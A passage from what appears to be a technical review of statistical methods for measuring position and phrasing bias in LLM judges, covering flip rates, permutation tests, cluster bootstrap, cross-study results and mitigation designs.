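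One likely reason verdicts still change at temperature 0 is that a server processes many requests together. The number of requests can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and rounding then produces slightly different results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one is chosen, and everything the judge writes afterwards depends on that choice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests this explanation, along with differences in hardware and in how requests are routed inside the model, but does not test any of them.

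Random changes mostly average out over a whole benchmark. The top five models in Gemini's ranking were the same in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the reference model to losing to it under any of the four judges. Noise matters more when models have similar scores. The top three models in Sonnet 4.5's Arena-Hard ranking differed between the two runs in more than half of the pairs compared.

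The rate of repeat disagreement also depends on the questions. Qwen3.8-27B's rate was 8.9% on open-ended user questions but only 2.6% on maths and science questions with a definite answer. An evaluator should therefore measure the rate on the same items as the bias test, with the same settings and at about the same time. Two runs per item are enough to estimate the rate, although they show very little about any single item. With 439 items and a rate of 8.9%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.7 percentage points either way.

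### What a flip rate measures

Let p be the probability that the judge picks answer X before a change to the prompt, and q the probability that it picks X afterwards. Assume that there are no ties. Two runs of the original prompt disagree if one picks X and the other picks Y, so

repeat disagreement = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The flip rate compares one run before the change with one run after it:

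flip rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq.

The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the repeat disagreement:

excess = p + q − 2pq − 2p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose an angry tone lowers the probability of verdict X from 0.9 to 0.7. The flip rate is 0.9 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.34 and the repeat disagreement is 0.18, so the excess is 0.16. An evaluator who looked only at the flip rate would think the tone's effect was about twice as large as this excess.

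The excess of 0.16 is a little smaller than the shift in probability, which is 0.2. The factor 1 − 2p is never larger than 1 in size, so the excess is never larger than the shift. For a judge that nearly always repeats its verdict, p is close to 0 or 1, and the excess almost equals the shift.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* measures the effect of a cue, the feature that the experiment adds or alters, by subtracting the rate at which verdicts change by chance from the rate at which they change with the cue. This can understate the effect. Suppose the cue changes 20 verdicts in 100 and chance changes 10 in 100. If the two are independent, chance reverses 2 of the 20 verdicts that the cue changed and changes 8 of the other 80. The evaluator sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, and subtracting 10 leaves 16 instead of 20. Dividing 16 by 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 would recover the 20, but only if the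 cue and chance are independent. They probably aren't, since both tend to change close calls, which is one reason the study doesn't make this adjustment.

The excess has two weaknesses. It is zero whenever p = 0.5, regardless of q, because a second verdict then has a 50% chance of differing from the first, with or without the cue. It is also negative when a cue makes the more likely verdict even more likely. If a cue raises the probability of X from 0.7 to 0.9, the flip rate is 0.34, but the repeat disagreement is 0.42. In an average over many items, these negative values offset positive ones and can hide a real effect.

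Both problems disappear if the evaluator also sends the changed prompt twice and subtracts the average repeat disagreement of the two versions:

p + q − 2pq − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

This symmetric excess is zero only if p = q, so its average over many items is zero only if no item's probability changed. The table compares the two corrections.

| p | q | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement before | Repeat disagreement after | Excess | Symmetric excess |
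|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The symmetric excess takes four requests per item instead of three, and its values are harder to interpret because they are squared, so 0.04 stands for a shift of 0.2. It is also harder to detect. In the last row, distinguishing 0.04 from zero takes far more items than distinguishing the ordinary excess of 0.20 from zero. The ordinary excess is therefore sensible for a judge that rarely contradicts itself, and the symmetric excess is better for a noisy judge or for items chosen because they are close calls.

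Judges that return probabilities allow a more direct comparison. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the typical such model's probability moved by only 0.003 on average when the model received the same prompt again. Four of the cues tested, including tone and position, moved it by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. Counting changed verdicts misses these shifts, which matter if the probability is used as a reward in training.

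### A large test with repeated prompts

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tests seven ordinary language models and eight typed decision models, its term for judges that return probabilities instead of text. Most of its material comes from CALM, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues that covers twelve biases of LLM judges. The study tests nine of these and omits the three that concern the judge's own reasoning or answers, because a typed decision model writes neither.

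Each item is a question with a better and a worse answer. For 533 maths and science questions, GPT-4-Turbo had written two correct answers, one less clear than the other. The other 439 items are open-ended questions from public training data, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. CALM always shows the better answer first, which would make a judge that favours the first answer look accurate. The new study therefore puts the better answer first in half of the items.

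Every judge receives the 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 changed prompts once, a total of 15,195 requests. Each changed prompt has one cue, such as a fake citation, extra padding or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. Many cues appear on the better answer in one prompt and on the worse answer in another. Both placements are needed because a bias against citations, for example, causes errors only when the better answer has the citation, and makes the judge look more accurate when the worse answer has it.

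Two of the tests act as controls. In one, GPT-4-Turbo broke the reasoning of the better answer. The verdict should then change, and the study counts the verdicts that don't. Without such a test, a judge that never changed its verdict would get a perfect result.

The other control adds a note that one assistant is a software engineer. For the typed decision models, this irrelevant note changed 2 to 5 verdicts in 100 beyond their repeat disagreement. Notes that named a social group, such as women or refugees, changed about as many, so the effect seems to come from adding a note rather than from its content. Most of these models have a repeat disagreement close to zero, so almost any edit can produce a small excess. To attribute an excess to a particular cue, an evaluator also needs to know how many verdicts a neutral edit changes.

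Correcting for chance changes the study's main comparison. By raw flip rate, the median typed decision model was steadier than the median language model of 2026 in eight of eleven tests. After the correction, it was steadier in only three.

### The permutation test within items

An excess can arise by chance, especially in a small experiment. A permutation test checks for this by comparing the observed result with the results after randomly shuffling the labels.

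In this invented example, the dataset has six items. The judge receives each original prompt twice, then three matched rewrites, which keep the content the same and change one cue. Here the cue is the tone of answer X, which is angry, sad or fearful.

| Item | First run | Repetition | Angry | Sad | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | X | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | X | Y |
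| 4 | X | X | Y | X | Y |
| 5 | Y | X | X | X | X |
| 6 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |

The verdict differed from the first run's in 13 of 18 cases (72%) with the rewrites and in 1 of 6 (17%) with the repetition, a difference of 56 percentage points.

If tone has no effect, a rewrite is just another run of the original prompt. The last four verdicts in each row are then interchangeable, and any one of them could equally well have been the repetition. The test in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses this as follows:

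1. Keep the first verdict of each item fixed.
2. Pick one of the item's other verdicts at random and treat it as the repetition. Treat the rest as the rewrites.
3. Do this for every item and calculate the excess again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the excess is at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one.

With six items we can work out the answer exactly. In items 1 and 2, only one of the four later verdicts matches the first, so the repetition matches it in a quarter of the shuffles. In items 3 and 4, two of the four match, which makes the probability one half. Items 5 and 6 don't affect the result, because their four later verdicts are identical. An excess of 56 points requires a match in all of the first four items, so

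p = 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

No shuffle gives an equally large excess in the other direction, since the lowest possible value is −33 points.

Real datasets have too many possible shuffles to try all of them, so the study draws 10,000 at random. If c of them give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (c + 1) / 10,001. Adding 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles prevents a p-value of zero, which can't be justified from a limited number of shuffles.

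With only one changed prompt per item, the permutation test becomes a paired sign test. Suppose a swap changes the verdict on 48 of 200 pairs and a repetition changes it on 14, with 5 pairs changing both times. Then 43 pairs changed only after the swap and 9 changed only on repetition. If the swap has no effect, each of these 52 pairs is equally likely to fall into either group, and a split of 43 to 9 has a p-value of about 0.000002. This test checks whether the swap changes more verdicts than repetition does, whereas the sign test in the previous section checked which position the changes favor.

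The permutation test shares the weaknesses of the excess. It can't reliably detect a cue that acts only on items where p = 0.5, however many items there are.

### Rewrites of the same item are not independent

Item 5 in the example produced three flips, but the repetition also disagreed with the first run, so one odd verdict in that run probably caused them. Rewrites of an item share a question and two answers, and all are compared with the same first verdict. If the answers are close in quality, many small changes may reverse the verdict, but perhaps none will if one answer is clearly better.

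Suppose an experiment has 150 items with eight rewrites each, or 1,200 verdicts. Let each outcome (flip or no flip) have variance σ², and let the correlation between two outcomes from the same item be ρ. The sum of the eight outcomes has a variance of

8σ² + 56ρσ² = 8σ²(1 + 7ρ),

because eight rewrites form 56 ordered pairs. If ρ = 0.4, this is 3.8 times the variance of eight independent outcomes. The 1,200 verdicts therefore carry only as much information about the flip rate as 1,200 / 3.8 ≈ 316 independent ones. With a flip rate of 30%, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.1 points either way, not the 2.6 that the raw count would suggest.

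More rewrites of the same item soon add little information. At a correlation of 0.4, eight rewrites are equivalent to 2.1 independent verdicts, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. If the evaluator instead used the 1,200 requests on 600 items with two rewrites each, the results would be equivalent to about 857 independent verdicts.

The correlation of 0.4 is made up, and an evaluator rarely knows the real one. The cluster bootstrap produces a confidence interval without it, by resampling whole items:

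1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, include its first run, its repetition and all of its rewrites.
3. Calculate the excess for this new dataset.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the six-item dataset, the excess per item is 100, 100, 67, 67, 0 and 0 points. One draw might contain items 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6, with an average of 44 points. The middle 95% of averages across all possible draws runs from 22 to 89 points. This interval is wide, but with so few items it may still be too narrow. Resampling the individual verdicts instead would wrongly treat the three flips of item 5 as three separate pieces of evidence.

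If several items share a question, the evaluator should resample whole questions, for the same reason that Zhu treated each question as one unit. The permutation test needs no such adjustment for rewrites of the same item, because it shuffles verdicts only within an item.

Resampling can also show whether more runs or more prompts would improve a ranking. *Pinned and Still Unstable* resampled the prompts of Arena-Hard and drew one of Gemini's ten verdicts for each comparison. Six of the nine neighboring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate. Averaging the ten runs, which removed most of the judge's noise, still left six pairs too close. More runs would hardly have helped, because the main limit was the number of prompts.

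### When an excess is large enough to matter

A few flips can produce a very small p-value if the judge almost never contradicts itself. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* covers 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test in which the verdict should not change. In 81 of them, the excess of flips over random changes was significant, even after a correction for the number of tests.

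The study therefore sets a smallest effect of interest in advance, at 5 percentage points, and treats any smaller bias as unimportant. It reports a bias if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 points, no bias if the whole interval is below 5 points, and an unclear result if the interval includes 5 points. It reports a bias for 43 of the 88 combinations.

A noisy judge can have few confirmed biases because many of its test results are unclear. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight typed decision models, with three in twelve tests. But it changed about one verdict in ten on repeated open-ended questions, which widened its intervals and left seven tests unclear. Its low count is therefore poor evidence that it is less biased than the others.

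The limit of 5 points is a matter of judgment. The median typed decision model counted as biased in 8.5 tests with a limit of 2 points and in 4 tests with a limit of 10 points. A sensible limit depends on how far apart the models being compared are.

### Reading the pattern of flips

The excess shows whether changing the prompt flips more verdicts than repeating it does, but not which side benefits. The lean, the difference between the flips in each direction, shows which side benefits, but not whether the flips exceed those from repetition. An evaluator needs both measures because each can miss an effect that the other detects.

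Suppose the judge is undecided on every item, choosing X with probability 0.5, and a cue raises that probability to 0.9. Adding the cue changes 50% of the verdicts, the same share that would change if the original prompt were run twice, so the excess is zero. But 45% of the verdicts change from Y to X and only 5% from X to Y, so the lean toward X is 40 points.

Changing the prompt can alter more verdicts than repeating it does, even without a net lean in one direction. Perplexity Decider, one of the typed decision models, repeated virtually all of its verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, but swapping the answers changed about 8 in 100, with almost no net lean toward either position. Noise can't explain that difference. The order seems to have helped the first answer on some items and the second on others. Tone could work in a similar way if anger made an answer to a complaint more convincing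 but an answer to a maths problem less so. Such effects may cancel out in a ranking, but they still make individual verdicts wrong.

The table gives a constructed example of each pattern, with 200 items and one changed prompt per item. With several rewrites per item, the flips are not independent, so the paired sign test is not valid for the lean, and the interval should come from the cluster bootstrap instead.

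| Pattern | Flips each way after the change | Changes on repetition | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean and excess | 36 and 12 | 10 | A bias toward one side, with a net lean of 12 points. |
| Lean but no excess | 90 and 10 | 100 | A bias that acts on close calls, where the excess cannot detect it. |
| No lean and no excess | 11 and 9 | 19 | Consistent with chance. Ruling out a bias that matters also requires both intervals to lie within the smallest effect of interest. |
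| No lean but an excess | 24 and 24 | 6 | Effects that differ by item and cancel out. Groups of items chosen in advance, such as maths and advice, may each show a lean. |
| No lean and a negative excess | 34 and 34 | 84 | The change strengthens verdicts that the judge already favored. |

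## How strong position bias is, and when it appears

The first measurements, from 2023, found severe position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench twice, to get pairs of answers similar in quality, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75.0% of pairs, partly because of the answer's label. When the researchers swapped the assistants' names, its consistency rose to 56.2%.

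Peiyi Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score two answers in a single prompt. One answer came from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the other from either ChatGPT or the much weaker Alpaca-13B. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of 80 questions when Vicuna was compared with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when it was compared with Alpaca. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

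In this second experiment, ChatGPT strongly favored the answer shown second, but in the earlier experiment, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had favored the answer shown first. One prompt asked for a winner and the other for two scores. The direction of a judge's bias is therefore not fixed, so an evaluator can't look it up and correct for it.

Shi and colleagues later collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. The strength and direction of the bias varied with the judge and the task. The bias also depended heavily on the gap in quality between the two answers, as the results for Vicuna had suggested, but only slightly on the length of the texts.

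### Results from 2026

The most favorable recent evidence for model judges comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, which swapped the order of the answers in 439 open-ended pairs and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same order was repeated. Of its two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one changed 37 more verdicts per 100 and the other changed 21 more. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each changed at most 6 more per 100.

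Typed decision models, which return a probability instead of text, also show position bias. All eight exceeded the study's limit of 5 points. The excess was as high as 24 in Tev1, a small model, and was 8 in Jev, one of the least affected. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that swapping the order changed 3.7% to 11.1% of Jev's verdicts, so at least this result seems to hold across data sets.

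Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a larger effect in recent models. They tested eight judges on LLMBar, the benchmark of misleadingly appealing answers. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four successive MiniMax releases. The newest of these, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four. These rates are not corrected for chance.

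Position bias varied widely among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench. The first answer's share of wins differed from one half by a median of 0.045. The difference was only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

The most extreme result is in *BayesJudge*, which had three judges compare summaries of the same news article. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders. It chose whichever came first in only one, and the other 113 fitted neither pattern. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second position, 273 to 27, with 29 cases fitting neither pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a much smaller bias. *BayesJudge* calls it effectively unaffected by position, but a sign test on its flips, 38 one way and 68 the other, suggests that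 position did affect it.

Chance can't produce a split of 794 to 1. A fault in the software that reads the verdicts could, but the same procedure gave unremarkable results for DeepSeek. Haiku's own record in other studies also makes a real bias plausible, at least in its direction:

| Material | Pairs | Verdicts that changed with the order | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student writing (Mercer) | 190 | 6% | All 12 flips to second place |
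| MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | 2,391 | 12% | Not given |
| JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | 350 | 16% | Not given |
| News summaries (*BayesJudge*) | 1,000 | 91% | 794 to second place, 1 to first |

The last percentage assumes that Haiku judged all 1,000 pairs in the data set. Even so, Haiku's flip rate ranges from 6% to about 91%, a wider gap than most studies find between their best and worst judges. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single figure for Haiku's position bias.

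### How much depends on the measure

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. Take the constructed example of 200 pairs with 36 flips to first place and 12 to second, and suppose that 10 verdicts change when the judge receives the same prompt again. This judge has

- a flip rate of 24%,
- an excess flip rate of 19 points,
- a net lean of 12 points,
- a first-place share that differs from one half by 0.06.

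An excess of 19 and a difference of 0.06 describe the same verdicts, though the first sounds much worse. The first-place share covers both orders, so its distance from one half is half the net lean. The median distance in Norman and colleagues' study, 0.045, therefore means a net lean of 9 points if there are no ties.

Their highest values are also larger than the flip rates allow when there are no ties. Each flip toward first place adds one extra first-place win among two verdicts, so the share of first-place wins can differ from one half by at most half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%, which allows a distance of at most 0.095, but the reported distance is 0.192. The reported distance exceeds the limit for nine of the 17 judges with both figures.

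Ties may explain the discrepancy. If they count toward the total, an unbiased judge that declares a tie in 20% of comparisons picks the first answer only 40% of the time, and so appears to have a bias of 0.10. The two figures also come from separate sets of runs. The flip rate is easier to interpret here. Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts after a swap and almost none when the same order was repeated, so the order clearly affected its verdicts, though how strongly it favored one position is less certain.

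The lowest estimate, Soumik's April 2026 figure of at most 0.04, also reflects how he measured bias. His test used identical answers, so it can miss a bias that appears on real pairs.

### Close answers and difficult tasks

A judge with a constant bias can have very different flip rates on different data. Suppose a judge internally rates answers on a ten-point scale and gives the first one an extra half point. Swapping the answers then reverses the verdict only if their ratings differ by less than half a point without the bonus. If 10% of the pairs in one data set and 60% in another are that close, the flip rates will be 10% and 60%.

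What matters in this example is how close the answers seem to the judge. In JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, one answer is objectively correct and the other is not, but a judge that can't solve the problem may see little to choose between them. For most judges in Norman and colleagues' study, the flip rate was higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Agreement with JudgeBench's labels | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
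|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The two judges that could nearly always identify the correct answer were less affected by answer order on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, where quality is more a matter of taste. So a benchmark that is hard for a weak judge can be an easy test of position bias for a strong one. An evaluator should test a judge on the pairs it will have to compare, or at least on pairs equally difficult for it.

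Yang and colleagues found a similar relationship across their eight judges, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate on LLMBar. The correlation doesn't show that position bias caused most of the errors. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the examples. If it was right on half of the 32% whose verdicts flipped, it was right on only about 45% of the rest, so it often chose the misleading answer even when the order made no difference.

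Similarity between answers can't fully explain Haiku's result on the news summaries either. DeepSeek judged the same material, and its verdict depended on the order in only 142 cases, compared with 908 for Haiku. The prompt also allowed ties, so Haiku could have declared one whenever it saw no difference. Haiku seems to have had an unusually strong preference on this task for whichever summary came second, and this preference showed up because many of the summaries were similar.

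### Newer models and written explanations

Judges have improved since 2023, but a model's release date doesn't reliably predict how strong its position bias is. When the two answers were swapped, GPT-5.4-mini (2026) changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs and GPT-4o-mini (2024) on 12.7%. On JudgeBench the newer model did much better, with 19.6% against 38.0%. Larger models aren't always more consistent either. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Qwen3-8B changed 37.3% of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap, compared with 31.5% for Qwen3-4B.

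The five judges with an excess of at most 6 are newer than any in Norman and colleagues' study, so their low figures may reflect real progress. But the study that produced those figures swapped only answers to ordinary user questions. It is still unknown whether the same judges stay as steady on harder material or on nearly identical summaries.

Another possible reason is that these judges had to explain their choice before giving a verdict. *BayesJudge* asked for only a single letter. Typed decision models don't write explanations either, and their bias is larger even when they share a base model with an ordinary judge. Clef, which is built on Qwen3.8-27B, had a higher excess after a swap than Jev's 8 points, while Qwen's was at most 6.

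This comparison is only suggestive, because Clef and Qwen differ in several ways. Clef had extra training for making decisions, received the question in a different form and returned its verdict as a probability. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* acknowledges that it can't tell which of these differences brings the bias back. Giving reasons first is not enough to prevent the bias. The four small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* all gave brief reasons before their verdict but still flipped on 31% to 50% of the JudgeBench pairs.

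Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the longer hidden reasoning that many recent models can produce where they could, partly to make the judges comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept a small allowance for reasoning, had almost no position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had none, had one of the largest biases. But Pro is also the more capable model, which could explain the difference. A convincing test would have one judge compare the same pairs with only a verdict, with a short explanation before the verdict, and with full reasoning.

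### Predicting a flip from a single verdict

Finding out whether a verdict depends on the order normally takes a second request. *Will the Judge Flip?* investigates whether the judge's internal state during the first request already contains a warning. A language model processes text in a series of layers, which pass along a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers recorded these numbers at the moment just before the judge gave its verdict, and used them as follows:

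1. They ran each judge on 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders and marked the pairs on which the verdict flipped.
2. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that gives each number in the recorded list a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of a flip.
3. They tested the probe on pairs that it had not seen in training, and kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split.

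In mathematical terms, if h is the recorded list and w the list of weights, the probe calculates

probability of a flip = σ(w · h + b),

where b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe sees nothing from the second request.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to one that doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four judges' probes scored between 0.62 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.85 (Qwen3-8B). On 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, they scored between 0.69 and 0.85 without further training.

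The probe might just detect which answer the judge is about to choose. If a judge favors the first answer, a vote for that answer already suggests that the verdict may flip. To test this, the researchers also compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same first choice. The scores fell, most noticeably from 0.85 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, but all four stayed above 0.6. The probes also did better than a prediction that combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the scores of its two possible verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the judge's first choice.

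Random variation between runs did not cause the flips. On 100 of the pairs, repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

An evaluator could use such a probe to request a second verdict only when a flip is likely. For Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench, about 53% of the pairs that the probe flagged did flip, averaged over the possible cut-offs, compared with 17% of all pairs. Second requests would therefore be much better targeted, though the probe would still miss many flips unless the cut-off were low. The study did not test a specific cut-off or measure how many requests it would save, and the method works only for models whose internals are accessible. The result also doesn't show why verdicts flip, because information that a probe can read may play no part in the judge's decision.

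If a judge returns probabilities, they can help identify verdicts that are likely to be reversed, and checking them takes less compute. Across most of the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, including the swap, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This may not work for every judge. In the probe study, the gap between the scores of the two verdicts was a fair predictor for Qwen3-8B (AUROC 0.74) but nearly useless for Llama-3.1-8B (0.52).

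### Telling the judge to ignore the order

The easiest remedy, telling the judge in the prompt to ignore the order of the answers, is not reliable. Every judge in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* received this instruction, yet the eight typed decision models and the two judges from 2024 all showed a clear bias. The study didn't test a prompt without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little.

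Worked examples in the prompt can reduce position bias. Zheng and colleagues used them to raise GPT-4's consistency between the two answer orders from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompt made each request about four times as expensive. Running each comparison in both orders costs half as much as that and doesn't rely on the judge to ignore order.

### Calling inconsistent pairs ties

Zheng and colleagues also proposed judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie unless the same answer wins both times, so that no model can gain from its place in the prompt. This takes two requests per pair and works with any judge, even one that returns only a letter.

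In the constructed example, the rule turns 48 of the 200 pairs into ties, so those verdicts are lost. If the evaluator applied it to Haiku's verdicts on the news summaries, fewer than 100 of the 1,000 pairs could still have a winner. The rule would keep the bias from affecting the ranking, but it would leave very little information for ranking. An evaluator who sees that many ties needs a different judge or a different prompt.

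The rule also records a tie for every inconsistent pair, whether the answers are equally good or the judge failed to detect that one is better. The evaluator should therefore store both original verdicts along with the tie.

### Averaging both orders

If a judge returns probabilities, the evaluator can instead average them over the two orders, which removes the position bias but doubles the number of requests. For the typed decision models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Removing the bias therefore made most verdicts no more correct than before, which makes sense if many of the verdicts that change with the order are on pairs the judge can't tell apart.

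Averaging gives a winner but can distort the judge's confidence. In a constructed example, the judge would prefer answer X with a probability of 0.8 if position had no effect. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are then about 1.39. Suppose that first place adds 2 to the log-odds and second place subtracts 2:

| | Log-odds for X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| X second | −0.61 | 0.35 |
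| Average | 1.39 | 0.66 |

The average of the probabilities is 0.66, below the original 0.8. Averaging the log-odds instead cancels the two position effects and gives 1.39, recovering the original 0.8. *BayesJudge* uses the same cancellation to separate a judge's preference from its position bias. The cancellation is exact only if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions. With two possible verdicts, both kinds of average pick the same winner, so the choice between them matters only when the probability itself is used, for example as a reward in training.

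This refinement isn't possible with a judge that returns only letters. If each order counts as half a win and the judge picks a different winner in each, both responses get half a point, the same as in a tie.

### When a second request is worth the money

The cost of the second request depends on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $2.59 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.02 for Perplexity Decider. Judging 10,000 pairs in the second order as well would therefore add about $73, $26 or $0.20, respectively. That is often acceptable for a single benchmark, but it may not be in training, where a judge may have to compare millions of answers.

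If the aim is to rank models, the evaluator can instead randomise the order and send only one request per pair. In the constructed example, where X wins 57% of the comparisons on average, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate depends on how the evaluator spends the requests:

| Design | Requests | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, one random order | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 200 pairs, both orders | 400 | ±6.0 points |
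| 400 pairs, one random order | 400 | ±4.9 points |

If you have 400 requests, judging new pairs is more useful than judging old ones a second time, as long as new questions are available. The second verdict usually agrees with the first, so it adds little on most pairs. Judging old pairs again becomes more useful only when more than about half the verdicts flip.

Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position bias from favoring either model overall, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts. In the example, about a quarter of the verdicts would have been different in the other order, and an evaluator can't tell which ones without running both. An evaluator who acts on single verdicts, for instance to decide which of two answers goes into a training set, therefore needs to run both orders, at least when the answers are close in quality. Even with random order, the bias also pulls a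 model's win rate toward 50%, because the better answer wins only about half of the affected pairs.

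## Designing a test for phrasing bias in the answers

To test for position bias, an evaluator only has to move the answers, and their wording stays the same. A test for phrasing bias has to change the wording, and it is hard to change an answer's tone without also making it longer, clearer or slightly less accurate. Most of the work goes into ruling out these other explanations for a changed verdict:

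1. Name one cue to change.
2. Write a matched rewrite of each answer, with the same content and only that cue changed.
3. Check the content before any judge sees the rewrites.
4. Add control edits that should make no difference.
5. Put the cue on the better answer and on the worse one, and show each pair in both orders.
6. Choose the tests, the treatment of ties and the smallest effect of interest before collecting verdicts.

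### One cue at a time

Suppose the cue is a friendly opening. Here are four invented versions of the answer about stale bread:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, which makes the crumb firm. |
| Matched rewrite | Happy to help! Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, which makes the crumb firm. |
| Neutral control | Here is why. Cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, which makes the crumb firm. |
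| Careless rewrite | Great question! Cold turns the starch in bread back into crystals, and that's why it feels hard. |

The careless rewrite is friendly too, but it also flatters the reader, avoids the technical term and is five words longer than the plain version. It leaves out the fact that cold only speeds up a process that happens anyway. If a judge prefers this version, the evaluator can't tell which change caused the preference, and if the judge rejects it, the loss of accuracy may be the reason.

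Language models write most of the rewrites in published tests, and they often change too much. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining several judges, reuses GPT-4 rewrites that add either rich formatting or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. Even a faithful rewrite may combine several cues. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to make answers sound angry for its CALM benchmark. One answer explained why "laughter" would not be on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". The angry version added that this was "not rocket science" and ended with "Get it right!", which is condescending as well as angry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had preferred the calm version to a competing answer, but it chose the competing answer over the angry version and criticized both the confrontational and the condescending tone.

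Giving the rewriter a narrow instruction helps. Chen and colleagues asked for one edit of a named type, ruled out adding or dropping facts, and kept the length within a set percentage of the original.

A test for length bias can't change length alone, because padding usually makes an answer worse. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik therefore tested padded answers and also 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short. A judge that likes long answers should prefer the padded version to the original and the original to the shortened one, while a judge that responds to quality should prefer the original both times.

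### Checking that the content is the same

A separate model can check whether the two versions contain the same numbers, entities and findings, regardless of style, as Chen and colleagues did. The check also has to confirm that both contain the same mistakes. For example, both versions of the dictionary answer wrongly claim that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet. If the error had been corrected in only the angry version, a judge would have had good reason to prefer that version.

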